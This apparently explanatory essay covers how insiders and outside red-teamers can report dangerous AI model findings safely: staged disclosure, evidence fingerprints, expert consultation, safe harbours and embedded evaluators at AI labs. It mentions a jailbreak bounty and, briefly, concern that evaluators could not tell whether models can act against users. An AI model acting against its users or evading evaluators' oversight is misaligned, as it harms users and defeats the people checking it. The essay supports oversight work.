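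Outside evaluators are in a weaker position. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says that legislators removed protections for them at the last minute. If a lab ignores an evaluator's warning, a confidentiality agreement can stop the evaluator from taking it to a regulator, or even to the lab's own board.

Grassley's bill would protect a freelance red-teamer whom the lab pays directly. But it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and evaluation groups often test models without the lab paying them. These groups employ their own staff, who would have no claim against a lab that cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a lab gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

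In 2002, Congress passed a law to protect people who reported fraud at companies listed on the stock market. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary that was not itself listed. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covered contractors' employees. Employees of subsidiaries and contractors who reported fraud in the meantime could not have known whether the law protected them.

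Illinois's emergency management agency will have to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an outside red-teamer could use the public form. But the law's whistleblower section would not protect them if the lab found out they had reported.

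## How can a report carry hazardous detail without passing it to attackers?

An insider who tells a regulator exactly how a model helps with a cyberattack has also given instructions for the attack. A report on a model's biological abilities, or on a gap in the security around its weights, carries the same danger. A channel for AI safety reports must therefore protect both the reporter's name and any hazardous detail, meaning technical content that would help someone cause harm if it leaked.

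Leaving this detail out often protects the reporter too. Labs usually record what each tester types into a model and what the model answers. If a report quotes one of those answers, the lab can search its records for the quote and find the account that received it.

### A mailbox worth stealing

A thief who broke into a mailbox of reports about several labs would learn whose weights were easiest to copy and which safeguards had failed. Organisations that hold labs' secrets already attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers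 reached nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A new tip line with three staff would be an easier target and might never notice a break-in.

Encryption doesn't help if an attacker controls the computer on which staff read the reports. Deleting reports promptly limits what a single break-in can expose, but the recipient is safer still never collecting the most dangerous material.

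### Three stages

In staged disclosure, the reporter hands over information in steps, and each recipient gets only what they need for their next decision.

1. The first message gives the type of concern and how serious it is.
2. The second says what evidence exists, where it is and who else has seen it.
3. The third contains the hazardous detail, and goes only to a recipient equipped to hold it.

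Suppose a lab hires a biologist to red-team an unreleased model, and the biologist finds that it gives serious help with a dangerous biological task. The biologist tells the lab, but the draft safety summary doesn't mention the finding.

The first message to a regulator can describe the consequences instead of the technique. It might say that the model gives people with basic laboratory training help they couldn't easily find elsewhere, that misuse could kill many people, and that the lab plans to release the model in three weeks. It would leave out the organism, the step in the work and the questions that produced the answers. That is enough for the regulator to decide how urgent the matter is and who should handle it. The message still needs encryption, because anyone who intercepted it would learn which model was worth attacking.

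In the second message, the biologist might say that the lab's testing platform holds nine relevant conversations and that the lab's head of biosecurity has seen the results. If the regulator has the legal power, it can then ask the lab for all its biology tests on its last three models and read the conversations there. The hazardous detail passes directly from the lab to the regulator, so the biologist never has to copy it and avoids one possible accusation of stealing trade secrets.

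The biologist is most at risk of being identified in this second stage. If only four people tested the model's biology that week, giving the date would narrow the suspects to four. The biologist could instead write "this quarter's biology tests", which would be enough for the regulator to find the conversations.

The third message is necessary only if the recipient can't get the records, or if the lab might delete them. The recipient would need someone who understands the biology, a computer that never connects to the internet, a log of who reads the file and a date for destroying it. Even then, if the recipient can get access to the model, it may be better for the recipient's own expert to test the model, which doesn't require the biologist's conversations.

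#### A fingerprint of the evidence

If the biologist fears that the lab will deny everything, their lawyer could keep a sealed copy of the conversations, provided the lawyer thinks this is legal. The biologist includes the copy's fingerprint in the first message, to prove later that nobody has altered the copy. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function calculates from a file of any length. Changing one word of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. If someone opens the sealed copy months later, the recipient calculates its fingerprint again and checks that it matches the one in the message.

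A plain fingerprint can expose the reporter, though. If the file were a marked copy, the lab could calculate the fingerprint of every version and see whose matched. The biologist can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before calculating the fingerprint, and keeping the string secret until the file is opened. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the conversations, since a hoaxer could fingerprint invented conversations too.

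#### Weak protection of the weights

The order changes if the danger is that someone could steal the weights. Only the lab's own staff can close the security gap, so they need the technical detail first, and quickly. An outside recipient needs to know that the gap exists, how long the lab has known about it and whether the lab has fixed it. An insider who doesn't trust the lab to respond could send the technical detail through the lab's anonymous channel and, at the same time, tell a regulator only that they had done so. If the lab did nothing, the regulator would know when it had been warned.

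### Which recipient should get which part?

Government AI security institutes are probably best equipped for the third stage. The UK's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models' biological and hacking abilities, so their staff can judge a report on either, and they have access to government systems for handling secrets. But they were not set up as regulators and depend largely on labs' permission to test models, which could make them reluctant to act on a leak.

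A regulator with power over the lab can often stop at the second stage. Since August 2026, the European AI Office has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. A regulator may have to release some of its files on request, but California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law.

Lawyers can usually keep what a client tells them out of court. They can also check the red-teamer's contract and remove identifying details before contacting anyone else. But few could judge whether a model's answer about biology is dangerous, and an ordinary law firm's computers are a poor place to store it. The red-teamer can get useful legal advice without showing the lawyer any of the model's answers.

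A journalist doesn't need the hazardous detail either, because the story is that the lab hid a result. Sending it anyway would mean relying on an editor's judgement, since courts in some countries can do little to stop publication. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government won a temporary court order blocking it, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

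Specialist nonprofits such as METR may understand a report as well as a security institute would. But American law gives insiders little protection for reporting to them, and the nonprofits can't order a lab to do anything.

| Recipient | Can it judge the science? | Can it make the lab act? | Where a cautious insider might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security institute | Yes | Usually not | Third stage, by an agreed secure route |
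| Regulator | Depends on its staff | Yes, if the danger breaks a rule it enforces | Second stage, if it can demand the records |
| Lawyer | Rarely | Only through a court or an authority | Second stage |
| Journalist | Rarely | Only through publicity | First stage, plus proof that the lab knew |
| Specialist nonprofit | Often | No | First stage, unless the lab has given it access |

### Asking an expert without revealing the problem

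Before reporting, the biologist may want to know whether the result is as alarming as it looks. The people best able to judge may work at other organisations, and describing the result to them could breach a confidentiality agreement. AIWI's free *Third Opinion* service puts an insider's question to outside experts without giving them any confidential information.

The insider submits the question through a GlobaLeaks site that opens only over Tor. AIWI tells people not to include confidential information, and to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and trying to guess who wrote it. AIWI's staff then help reword it, usually over anonymous calling software with the camera off. They look for experts who have no meaningful connection with the insider's organisation, and the insider can suggest names or refuse anyone they don't know. The experts see the question only after agreeing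 to keep it confidential.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs and has noticed that the lab doesn't publish its model tests. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" AIWI helps him ask instead how labs should decide whether to publish tests, when they should hold them back and what leading labs have done in public. Three researchers answer over the next three weeks. Tom then applies their answers to facts he has told nobody.

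The biologist could similarly ask an expert how much a model would have to improve a beginner's performance on a hazardous laboratory task before an AI lab should delay releasing it. The question doesn't name the lab, the model or the task. An answer such as "any clear improvement" or "only if the beginner can complete the whole task" gives the biologist a standard to compare with the result.

The service works less well when the worry is about specific details. If the biologist isn't sure whether a particular answer is correct, asking a general question won't settle it. Gathering opinions can take several weeks, so a release three weeks away might come first, though AIWI says it can try to speed this up. AIWI can't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

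The promise of secrecy also has limits. AIWI's staff hear the caller's voice. Experts may draw on a question in their own research but may not say where it came from. AIWI deletes conversations after 21 days without activity, but a court might order it to hand over anything it still has. AIWI recommends that insiders use an AI model running on their own computer to remove their writing style from what they write.

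If the answers leave the insider more worried, AIWI can put them in touch with a whistleblower organisation whose conversations with insiders are legally privileged. Where the law permits, AIWI also introduces the experts to that organisation. The insider's lawyers then don't have to search for someone who understands the problem, and any confidential facts reach the experts only under legal supervision.

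### What outside red-teamers sign

An outside red-teamer learns about a danger under a contract written for a single test, rather than through a job as an employee usually does. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a universal jailbreak, a single set of instructions that got past a model's safeguards on all ten biology and chemistry test questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI.

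There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but an agreement that covers all findings also stops the tester from revealing that the lab has ignored one. A better contract could forbid the tester to disclose the prompts and answers to anyone the lab hadn't approved, while allowing them to tell named public bodies that a serious problem existed and where the records were. This follows the first two stages of staged disclosure, so the lab would lose little legitimate secrecy by agreeing.

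Labs' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get harmful answers, so people who test public models for dangerous behaviour without a contract can lose their accounts or face legal threats. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to offer a legal safe harbour, under which they would not sue people who did good-faith safety research and followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, under which companies would not suspend those people's accounts for that research. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

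A safe harbour would make being identified less risky, but it wouldn't make anyone anonymous. If the company decides what counts as good faith, it can withhold protection from the researcher whose findings embarrass it most. The proposal was also about testing products that outsiders can already use, so it wouldn't release the biologist from an agreement about an unreleased model.

#### Borrowing from software security

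Security researchers have a long-standing compromise for hazardous detail called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline for fixing it, normally 90 days for Google's Project Zero team. After the deadline, the researcher can publish, so the maker can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

This is harder to apply to AI. A software maker can usually fix a flaw with an update, but a lab may not be able to remove a model's knowledge of biology without retraining it, and it can't recall a model whose weights are already public. Publishing the details after 90 days could then help attackers without leading to a fix. For a dangerous ability, it would be safer to publish only the first-stage facts when the deadline passes.

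The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. A red-teamer who tells only one lab leaves the others exposed, but telling five labs separately creates five chances of a leak. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and a coordination centre that would pass each report to the affected developers. The centre would make reporting simpler, but it would be another valuable target for hackers.

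*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) suggests a wider scheme in which labs would report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts. Governments could use this information to design better rules, and other developers could look for the same danger in their own models. If the scheme worked well, the biologist's result would reach the government without the biologist having to send it. But the lab would write the report, and in this example the lab is leaving the result out. A regulator could use insiders' first-stage messages to check whether a lab's official reports were complete.

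### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. This could avoid much of the risk of leaking hazardous detail, because the evaluators can read it on the lab's own machines and an insider wouldn't have to send it anywhere.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy. It said it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

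METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first published assessment, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to share its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to keep back information that could help other AI developers, so they give little indication of how Anthropic would treat a finding that could help an attacker.

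Anthropic had more power over METR's work under the earlier terms but used it less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. They had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team saw much more. Deeper access lets assessors find more but also gives the lab more to redact.

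OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce also writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

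| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the lab can ask to remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the assessor say that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
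| Another limit on publishing | None in METR's summary of its redaction terms | Rules on what employees say | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The limit on Transluce would matter to the biologist, whose model is unreleased, because Transluce could not publish anything about such a model while it remained internal. Its full, unredacted findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a danger even if the public never hears about it.

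Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, used that right to write that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. If the biologist's conversations fell outside the agreed scope, an assessor might be unable to open them.

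#### May staff talk to them freely?

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which address the handling of hazardous detail only indirectly. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a remark, OpenAI learns that somebody made it. If only a few employees had spoken to Apollo about that subject, OpenAI could quickly guess who it was. It is safer for Apollo to find the evidence independently. If an employee suggests looking at the biology tests from the spring, Apollo can search for those records and cite them without mentioning the conversation.

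The same risk exists at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR held about fifteen interviews with staff. If METR asked a pointed question the next day, a manager who knew the schedule would have at most about fifteen suspects. Assessors could widen the pool of suspects by interviewing many more staff, as nuclear inspectors do.

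Assessors' use of lab equipment is another weakness. Anthropic supplies company devices to METR's team, and OpenAI does the same for Transluce's. An employee who messages an assessor through the lab's chat system leaves a record on the lab's servers, and talking in person leaves less of one.

Some critics doubt that embedded assessors are independent enough to be trusted. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Before confiding in an assessor, an insider should therefore find out whether the assessor is friends with the manager concerned. These ties don't show that METR's findings are biased.

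The dismissals at OpenAI make these gaps more serious, because Korbak had been METR's contact there. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that the freedom to work with outside experts without fear, under well-defined procedures, is itself a safety mechanism. A lab could provide much of this by promising in writing that staff may privately raise any safety concern with an embedded assessor, and that it won't search its records to find out who did. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A rule protecting staff who talk to these evaluators would fit in that proposal.
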